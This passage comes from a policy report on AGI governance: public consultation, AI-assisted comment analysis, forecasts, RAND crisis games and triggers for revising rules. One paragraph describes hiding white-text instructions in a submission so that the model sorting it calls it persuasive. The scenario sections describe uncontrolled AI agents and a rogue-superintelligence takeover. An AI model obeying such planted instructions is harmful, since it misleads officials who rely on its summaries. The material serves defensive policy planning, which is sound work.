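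This access may have changed the text. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. The same draft softened several copyright duties. For example, it replaced a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final code still leaves discrimination out of the four risks that signatories must always assess, though they must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

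This sequence suggests that lobbying caused the changes, but doesn't prove it. The drafters may have had a legal reason. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights nonprofit, opposed the change but traced it to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a systemic risk has to come from a model's most advanced capabilities. Developers also didn't get everything they wanted. Under the final code, their web crawlers have to avoid sites known for publishing copyrighted works without permission, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* explains. Outsiders can compare the drafts to see what changed, but they can't trace each change to a comment and a reason.

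Another dispute concerns the consultancies that the Commission hired to support the drafting. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A conflict of interest matters even in clerical work like this, because a busy expert may read only the summary.

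The other dispute is about correcting the code. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, but a member of the European Parliament argued that the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked, among other things, why the Commission thinks it can't assess individual parts. If the Commission is right, a citizen who finds a mistake in one line has nobody to ask for a correction. A government that uses outside drafters should name the official who can amend their text before the drafters finish their work.

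### Ten thousand comments on the American plan

The Trump administration asked the public in February 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain. The Federal Register (2025) notice said the plan would define actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering companies. People had until 15 March to reply. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of their comments in April, so outsiders could compare them with the plan that followed in July.

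*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, found that individuals sent about 93 percent of the 10,068 submissions. Around 95 percent of the individuals' submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many were about artists. IFP judged more than 90 percent to be extremely short and non-substantive.

The plan doesn't mention copyright. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared the plan with the 755 submissions from organisations and found that it adopted several common requests, including worker training and investment in energy for data centres. The plan left out a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which were also common requests. It added ideas that few organisations asked for, such as a campaign against "woke AI". It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund that state.

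Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to find the main topics in the comments and in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns, with individuals' concerns less represented. Companies may have persuaded the White House, but the administration had promised to remove barriers to AI before anyone wrote in, so it may already have agreed with them. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the companies also disagreed among themselves.

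The White House was free to reject the artists' argument, and Trump gave a reason in his speech launching the plan, when he said that copyright enforcement shouldn't hold back innovation. But the plan itself doesn't mention that thousands of people had raised the subject. American law doesn't require the government to consider comments on a plan. For a binding regulation, an agency must consider the comments it receives on the proposed rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores an important objection.

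### Polis and Taiwan's online assemblies

Polis is free software for finding statements that opposing groups agree on. A participant writes a short statement, such as "developers should report serious incidents", and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes most of the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements with support in every group.

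One of its measures multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose that one group has 900 people and another has 100:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Multiplied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should police themselves | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| Developers should report serious incidents | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.46 |

An ordinary poll would rank self-policing first, but Polis would rank incident reporting higher because both groups support it. The drawback is that vague statements win agreement most easily. Everyone in this example could support reporting "serious incidents" and still disagree about whether the Medicare breach was one.

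Taiwanese volunteers and officials used Polis in 2015 to discuss Uber, which taxi drivers wanted the government to stop. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on matters such as safety and fair treatment of drivers, and later rules on app-based taxis included several of those points.

Taiwan combined online discussion with random selection to consult the public on AI. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought 447 people together in small video groups to discuss misleading online content, including scam advertisements that use AI to imitate celebrities. The participants strongly supported making platforms verify who places an advertisement. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with such a requirement. Fraud was already a political priority in Taiwan, so the assembly may have made the requirement easier to pass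 rather than prompted it. Of these cases, Taiwan's is still the closest to a random panel whose advice became law, and the process took about four months.

### Using language models to sort the replies

Reading 10,000 submissions at five minutes each would take one person about five months, so governments have begun to use language models for some of the reading. The model first proposes themes, such as "the deadline is too short", and then assigns each submission to one or more of them. Officials can correct the themes between these two steps, when corrections take the least work.

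The UK government tested a tool called Consult this way in 2025, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Scottish officials refined the themes and, because this was the tool's first live use, also reviewed every reply by hand. The government reported that the tool and the manual review produced nearly identical results. Reviewing every reply by hand is a good way to start, but the tool saves little work until officials trust it enough to check only a sample.

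Canada's government gave people 30 days in October 2025 to comment on its AI strategy, while a task force of fewer than 30 experts prepared separate advice. More than 11,300 people took part. The industry department used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to help analyse their answers, and published a summary in February 2026. All four companies had an interest in the strategy, and Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. That doesn't mean the models favoured anyone, but a department in this position should publish its prompts and have people check a random sample of the results.

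Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the Canadian summary gave an illusion of consensus when the task force's own reports conflicted. Summaries tend to hide disagreement, whoever writes them. Readers can catch this if they have the original comments, but the Canadian government doesn't publish comments, for privacy reasons. Aaronson and Moreno therefore left Canada out of their comparison.

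A single accuracy figure can also hide a serious failure. Suppose 20 of 10,000 replies point out the same loophole. A tool that misses all 20, but makes no other mistake about that theme, is 99.8 percent accurate on it. Officials also need to know the tool's recall, which is the share of relevant passages it flags, and its precision, which is the share of passages it flags that are relevant.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence in American comments on AI. The researchers had people mark up about 100 documents by hand and compared the results with those of a Google model. The model found about 90 percent of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82 percent of the sentences it picked out did cite one. It missed about a third of the organisations that commenters belonged to. Claude Opus 5 then classified the harder sources, and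 the researchers kept only the half of its answers that it rated as high-confidence. When they checked 623 of those by hand, 620 were right. They coded the other half themselves, and a ministry could sensibly divide the work in the same way.

Many public comments can be lost before a model reads them. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments and removed 10,452, including 8,327 from individuals, because they were too short. This filter is reasonable in a study of citations, but a ministry that copied it would discard most of what the public sent. IFP similarly counted recommendations only in the 721 submissions from organisations that it judged most likely to contain policy ideas. It reported 4,784 recommendations but gave no figure for how accurately its AI had extracted them.

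Short comments from individuals can be useful. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on American rules, found that nearly one in ten comments from individuals were technical. It also found that half of the provisions that received comments received no more than two. If a filter removes one of these comments, officials may never see the objection it raised.

Someone can also hide an instruction in a submission, in white text on a white page, telling the model to describe it as persuasive. Officials should remove hidden text and read a random sample of the submissions the software sets aside. The International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability* summarises similar advice to the European Commission that its AI tools should produce accurate results, allow the Commission to give reasons for its decisions and stay under human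 oversight.

### Expertise, money and time

A safety threshold partly determines how much risk the public takes on in return for better medicine or cheaper services. People without technical training can say how much risk they would accept, even though they can't tell an official whether a hacking test needs ten attempts or a hundred. Engineers have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, and many of the best qualified work for companies that the rule would cover. Surveys of specialists, such as the Millennium Project's on AGI licences, have the same limits. A citizens' assembly can put the question to ordinary people after they have heard from experts who disagree. The organisers could still steer it by choosing the experts, so each side should be able to nominate some.

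The objection that well-funded firms dominate is stronger. Earlier work reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They don't seem to gain it by citing more research. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cite more research and law. The European case suggests that one way businesses can gain influence is through meetings that others can't attend. Technical standards raise the same worry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society made up only 9 percent of the members of the committee that writes the AI Act's standards.

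Companies can also buy the appearance of public support. The US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. Language models make fake comments cheaper to produce. Officials should judge comments by their arguments, never by their number. They should also publish a note of every meeting with a developer, release each draft to everyone on the same day, and pay small organisations for the time they spend reviewing it.

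Consultation is slow when it goes badly. The EU code was due on 2 May 2025 but was published ten weeks late, leaving developers 23 days before the duties began. But short deadlines also cause problems. Canadian civil society groups protested that 30 days was too short and organised their own consultation. Two-week deadlines in Brussels suited companies with large policy teams better than nonprofits, many of which had one or two people following the whole process.

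Most AGI rules can wait three months for comments, since legislatures take longer than that. If a model is already causing harm, a regulator should issue a temporary rule at once, consult while it is in force, and let it lapse after six months unless the comments support keeping it.

### A record of requests and decisions

Few of these governments told people what had happened to their comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Newsom had convened, came closer than most. The group published a draft, received more than 60 responses, and in the final report summarised them and explained how it had used them. But it didn't attribute the comments to individuals, so commenters can't easily find the reply to their own points.

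A ministry could go further with a public table. This invented one is for a national version of California's incident-reporting rule:

| Who asked | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer | Extend the deadline from 15 to 30 days | Refused | Developers can send a short report first and amend it later |
| A security researcher | Add the date of discovery to the form | Accepted | Without it, officials can't tell whether a report is late |
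| A hospital association | Make developers tell the victim | Accepted | Australia's government heard about the Medicare breach 12 weeks after it happened |
| The citizens' panel | Cover near misses | Accepted in part, with a report every three months | The office couldn't handle each near miss within days |
| 2,300 individuals | Make developers pay artists for training data | Passed to the copyright ministry, which will reply by 1 June | This rule covers only incidents |
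| Nobody (the ministry's own change) | Exempt models that only the armed forces use | Added | The armed forces have their own reporting channel |

The last row is there because some of the most important changes come from inside government, as they did in the American plan. The record should treat requests made in private meetings the same as written ones. It should name the clause that changed and the office that made the decision, and link to the full submission unless its author has a good reason to keep it private.

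The table should mark a comment as "accepted" only if the text changed because of it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 American federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to the study, this is because agencies mention comments partly to protect a rule in court. A government can reasonably refuse a comment if it gives a reason, but the table should record the comment as refused.

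Answering each of IFP's 4,784 recommendations separately would be too much work, but many of them are for the same thing, so officials could merge them. If that left 400 distinct requests and each answer took half an hour, one person could finish the record in about five weeks. The ministry should publish the table with the near-final text and give people two weeks to point out any request it has misread or left out.

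## Planning tools and scheduled revision of rules

A rule can stop fitting the models within a year, even if the ministry answered every comment on it. This affects planners most, because they commit money years in advance. The EU, for example, sets its budget for seven years at a time. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected it the following year. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report. The phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague for anyone to say for certain whether she was right.

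### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Published forecasts of AGI still range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". In the same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, Inc. Russia reports. Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The median forecast from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

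Some of the gap comes from definitions. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional across non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Negele and colleagues require only that AI match people at most economically useful cognitive work. Benaich gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score Benaich's prediction a year from now. The complaint is fair because Benaich scores his own predictions every autumn. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

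Forecasts also change quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis's forecast went from five to ten years away in December 2025 to around 2030 in May and 2028 or 2029 in October. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously, so planners shouldn't treat his dates as a neutral estimate.

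The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its estimates even faster. In August 2026 its most bullish member gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it, would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR added that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it, which is a wide range to base a national plan on.

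The track record partly favours the early forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public did worst, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right if forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise but overestimated how well high-scoring systems would perform at work.

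A planner can decide when to start preparing without knowing when AGI will arrive. She can take the earliest arrival date she considers credible and subtract the time the preparation needs. If a testing laboratory takes two years to build and staff, and AGI might arrive at the end of 2028, the ministry has to start at the end of 2026. If AGI arrives in 2050 instead, the ministry will have built the laboratory early, but the staff can test ordinary frontier models in the meantime.

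### Six doublings in two years

METR tracks the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how fast that length was doubling. Kokotajlo's figure was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the growth in the meantime is:

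2^(24 ÷ 4) = 2^6 = 64

If models could manage one-hour tasks when the drafters started, they could manage 64-hour tasks, about eight working days, when the law took effect. Task length would grow about 40-fold with Lifland's doubling time, and about 21-fold with the 5.5 months that both men had assumed earlier.

Two years is also optimistic for a big law. The EU's AI Act took more than three, from April 2021 to August 2024. ChatGPT was released during that time, and the negotiators had to add duties for general-purpose models that weren't in the Commission's first draft.

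The 64-fold figure describes well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. Naam reports that OpenAI's measure of real research work, at an 80 percent success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But even if the true doubling time were a year, models would handle tasks four times as long by the time the law passed, so the argument for revising rules would still hold.

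### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners describe several possible futures, including unlikely ones, and work out what the government would need in each, whereas forecasters estimate how likely a future is.

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day scenario exercise in Ottawa with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how they built the scenarios from three uncertainties: which of five paths AI progress would follow by 2030, from a stall to an exponential rise; whether people could reliably control the systems; and whether there would be many leading developers, two close rivals or one far ahead. These gave 30 possible combinations, from which they chose five.

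| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: little better than today, and controllable | Criminals and terrorists misuse AI | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced, but short of AGI | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage the disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
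| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI: superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to stop anyone building it |

Three of the five futures involve superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose extreme futures because they think governments neglect them, so the selection doesn't imply that all five are equally likely. They consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely on a short timeline, but they included that future because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

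Their most questionable choice was to leave out a scenario for AGI. They reason that a developer could run many copies of an AGI at high speed and reach superintelligence almost at once. That may be right, but a shortage of chips or electricity could stretch the interval between AGI and superintelligence to several years, when AGI rules would matter most. A government drafting such rules should add an AGI scenario.

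Scenarios are useful when planners test a proposed rule against each one. A state testing office would be worth having in all five scenarios, and in the AGI case too. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments like this "no regret". A licence for large training runs, by contrast, would take developers time and money for little gain in a stall, but in the rogue scenario it would have to be in force before the dangerous system existed. Governments should therefore draft the licensing law now and agree in advance on the evidence that would bring it into force.

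Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that governments should have plans even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years is only 5 percent. Their argument holds for cheap measures. Suppose a $50 million programme would prevent $2 billion of damage if AGI came. At a 5 percent chance, the programme is worth $100 million on average, twice its cost. A 5 percent chance wouldn't justify rebuilding the tax system around mass unemployment, but it might justify paying someone to plan how to do it.

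Good scenarios don't guarantee action. In February, *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, offered four more scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, pointed out that the national AI strategy Canada published in June covered economic benefits at length but left out security and military matters. A contributor to the network's *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider* cites the Ottawa exercise and adds that more than 30 MPs and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. AGI could threaten Canada's security even if Canada doesn't build it, just as an agent that Australia didn't build broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

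### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a role-play series called Infinite Potential to see what people do when they have an hour to decide, which a written scenario can't show. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly its first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

Ten to sixteen people play the US president's senior security advisers for two hours, with no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, they discuss what to recommend, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

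*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attack came from AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

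The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work with it at the same time, so all four groups argued about attribution, and several players wanted the government to invest in faster ways of tracing AI attacks. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

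Rule-makers can learn more from what the players lacked than from what they chose. The players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down the rest, but didn't know which machines were in use, which were vulnerable, or how to reach the companies that ran them. They also had no agreed channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous devices, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A legislature could address some of this in advance by requiring operators to keep an inventory of their machines and a contact who can be reached at night.

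In another scenario, players hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government help. Across six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. Differences in definition that can look academic in a statute led players to disagree about how much risk of conflict with China to accept.

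In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a third scenario ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

These exercises are good at exposing missing information and powers. They can't show how likely a rogue AI is, because RAND wrote it into the story, or that the players' plan would have worked, because the only opposition was scripted. All four groups asked for better attribution, which partly reflects what crises are like and partly the choice to withhold the culprit's identity. The players also weren't a cross-section of government. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom played together in one run.

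RAND plans a better test, in which some later groups will get the tools that earlier ones asked for. A government could test a draft rule the same way. Half the groups would work under a rule requiring developers to report incidents within 24 hours, half would work without it, and the government would compare how long each half takes to identify the source of the attack. A dozen runs wouldn't prove that the rule works, but they might reveal practical problems, such as a telephone number that is hard to find in the text.

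### Three national plans

The proposals available to planners in Europe, the United States and Canada differ mostly in how much a government would have to decide now.

Negele and colleagues make the most modest proposal. They want the president of the European Commission to ask an independent lead author with technical credibility and high political standing to write an "AGI Preparedness Report". After reviewing about 300 publications, they judged Europe unprepared because its governments know too little about frontier AI, it has little leverage over the companies and countries building the technology, and its existing strategies don't fit together. The report would address how Europe can benefit economically without losing its sovereignty, prepare institutions and society for rapid change, and contribute to international stability. Ideally, the author would finish it within six months and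 present it to the EU's heads of government.

Commissioning another report is a sensible first step when 27 governments have to agree on the facts. The six-month limit matters because the length of tasks AI can complete would grow nearly threefold in that time if it doubled every four months. The report should therefore state which of its findings depend on the models available when it was written.

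*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is closer to a set of instructions. It calls for three capacities:

- **Situational awareness:** officials can detect and understand new AI risks. CNAS would make CAISI, the US testing office, the lead agency for this and fund it properly.
- **Policy agility:** officials can change the rules quickly. They would write contingency plans for particular AI risks and report to Congress regularly.
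- **Incident response:** agencies and companies practise together, and review what went wrong after each real incident.

CNAS recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. This is the right idea and comes close to a revision trigger, but "inadequate" needs a clear definition. A company that delays access by a month might be obstructing the testers or fixing a server. Without a stated limit, officials will argue about whether the delay counts while the model goes on sale.

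The most urgent plan is *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, which Tessari L'Allié (2025) wrote for the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada. He takes seriously the possibility of AGI in one to three years. He asked the federal government to set up a permanent AGI task force under the prime minister, start global talks and host a summit, strengthen the country's economy and defences, and consult the public nationwide on whether and how to build AGI, all by the third quarter of 2026.

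One merit of this plan is that planners can check it against the calendar. The deadline has passed, and the June strategy doesn't mention security, which suggests that the government did not accept at least part of the plan. The plan's weakness is that it ties everything to one near-term forecast. Backup systems for hospitals and power stations are worth having even if AGI is 20 years away, but a ministry that sets other work aside for a crisis due in 18 months will lose credibility if the crisis doesn't come.

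### Reviews, expiry dates, triggers and version histories

All these plans will become outdated, and so will any rules based on them. A legislature can use four methods to provide for a rule's revision, and each fails in a different way.

A **fixed review** requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date. For example, California reviews its compute threshold every year. Planners like fixed reviews because they know the dates in advance. But a review can end in a report that nobody acts on, and AI can change a great deal between reviews.

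An **expiry date** ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress on AGI that could last only two years and would have the power to summon the heads of AI companies. A time limit makes a new body easier to accept and forces a decision about its future. Under Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, most temporary powers expired after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them.

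A rule with an expiry date can lapse because of an unrelated dispute. An American law from 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress revived it only in November. Expiry suits emergency powers and experimental bodies, but a basic AGI safety duty should be reviewed instead, with the old rule in force until the legislature replaces it.

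A **revision trigger** obliges an authority to act when a stated condition occurs. Governments already use triggers in other fields. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefit start in a state when its insured unemployment rate reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent above the average for the same period in the previous two years. Even a trigger based on good data needs maintenance. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years, and the formula would have cut off benefits while jobs were still scarce. In December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead.

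A **public version history** lets people follow changes to a rule. Each entry should give the version number, the exact words or numbers that changed, the reason, the evidence and the date the change takes effect. The history should also keep the old text available, since an engineer may need to show which version applied when a training run started.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a decent model for explaining a revision. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, he and his colleagues listed the causes. Some were new evidence, such as results for recent models. Another was a change of judgement. He had thought full automation would require AI to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, and he lowered this to one-year tasks. A regulator that moves a threshold should separate new evidence from changes of judgement, because outsiders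 can check the evidence but may reasonably dispute the judgement.

### A sample schedule of triggers

This invented schedule is for a country with a testing institute, a separate regulator and an independent audit office. Its numbers are meant as a starting point for debate.

| Indicator | Level | Responsible body | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that a model completes half the time | 40 hours | Testing institute measures; regulator decides | 60 days | Decide whether to require tests before internal use |
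| Success on the official hacking test, with ten attempts | 20% | Testing institute | 14 days | Developer must let the institute test its safeguards before release |
| Best score on any official test | 80% | Testing institute | 90 days | Replace the test |
| Speed of AI progress at any developer, compared with 2020–2024 | Twice as fast for two quarters | Regulator, using developers' confidential data | 30 days | Brief the legislature and decide whether to propose a licence |
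| Refused or late access for testers | Two cases in a year | Testing institute | 30 days | Government puts its prepared bill on compulsory access to a vote |
| Models just above the compute threshold | None reaches a danger level for 18 months | Regulator | 90 days | Decide whether to raise the threshold |
| Time since the last full review | 12 months | Audit office | 60 days | Publish a review of the whole schedule |

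The triggers for hacking and for worn-out tests work automatically. Most of the others require the regulator to make a decision but let it choose what to do, and it would have to publish its reasons even if it changed nothing. The access trigger provides the test that CNAS's fallback plan lacks. The compute trigger can relax a rule, which matters because a schedule that could only tighten rules would lose the support of developers and of anyone who shares Naam's doubts.

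The schedule lets planners list the work that each trigger will require without having to agree on when it will be met. They know that the regulator will have 60 days once the first trigger is met, so they can budget for staff to be available. Citizens can see what would make the government act. In case officials are slow to notice that a developer has reached a level, citizens should also be able to submit evidence of it and get an answer within two weeks.

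### When a test stops measuring

The first row of the schedule would already have failed if the institute had borrowed METR's tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks could not reliably show that a model had reached the 40-hour trigger. At a four-month doubling time, the longest time horizon would grow from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, so the best models could pass the trigger within the year while the official reading remained "at least 16".

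Small corrections to a measurement method can also change which models a rule covers. In March 2026, METR revised its method, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Under a rule with a 12-hour threshold, a model measured at 13 hours could have dropped to 10.4 and no longer been covered, even though the model itself had not changed.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

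Most of the useful information probably came in an even shorter period. Test scores tend to rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again. If Tier 4 followed the standard S-shaped curve between those two scores, the best result went from 20 to 80 percent in about six months. An annual review could have found the test too hard in one year and too easy in the next.

The two scores also come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A trigger that named only "FrontierMath Tier 4" would not have specified which set counted. Errors can also hide saturation. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90 percent, so a rule that replaces the test only at 100 percent would never take effect. The sample schedule therefore replaces a test at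 80 percent.

The schedule needs a clause for periods when a test is no longer useful and its replacement isn't ready. The safest default is to treat a level as reached if the institute can't show that a model is below it. Developers could fairly object that this would penalize them for the state's delays. Limiting this default to 90 days, with one extension if the regulator publishes its reasons, would meet much of that objection and give the institute a strong reason to write new tests before it needs them.

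Some indicators have no such ceiling. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that time horizons have "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of coding. They now also use revenue and "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how quickly that gain doubles.

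Uplift is closer than a mathematics score to what a planner worries about, but the companies hold the evidence. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so a regulator would need the power to demand them. The estimates are also rough. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's progress includes the sample trigger of twice as fast, so two honest officials could disagree about whether the company had reached it. Accountants can measure revenue much more exactly, but a company can earn more simply because it cut prices and found more customers. A trigger should therefore use at least two indicators that fail for different reasons, and an expensive action should depend on both.

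### How often rules should change

Developers have good reasons to want stable rules. A large training run takes months of preparation, and a company that keeps redesigning its tests spends less time on the results. Small companies suffer more because they have fewer people to read the updates. Stability is also one of Fuller's requirements for law.

Hassabis went further in October, when he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better and said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", the Free Press Journal reports. He may be right about rules that are hard to undo, but a wrong rule with an early review does much less harm than a permanent one. If Todd's findings hold, a government that waits for certainty will probably wait too long. Hassabis himself proposes a standards body that starts with voluntary tests and revises them often, which is a way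 of learning while the rules are in force.

Flexibility also creates a political risk, because a regulator that can change a number quickly could loosen it if the companies it regulates lobby for it. The sample schedule should therefore make loosening slower than tightening. The regulator could tighten a number within limits set by the statute, but would have to publish its evidence and invite comments before loosening one. The legislature could overrule either decision.

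Letting the parts of a rule change at different speeds eases most of the conflict between stability and adaptability. The statute should contain what rarely needs to change: who has a duty, what harm the duty is meant to prevent, who enforces it and how to appeal. The regulator should keep the test versions and thresholds in a separate schedule. A developer could finish a training run under the planning and record-keeping rules that applied when the run started, but would have to pass the current safety tests before release, because the public can learn little about a new model from an old test.

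The regulator could change the schedule on two fixed dates a year, with 90 days' notice, and use temporary rules for emergencies. New evidence that just missed one deadline would take about nine months to affect the rule. If task length doubles every four months, it grows nearly fivefold in nine months, compared with 64-fold during a two-year legislative process. Developers would always know the ordinary rules for at least the next three months.

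## Rules and thresholds kept secret

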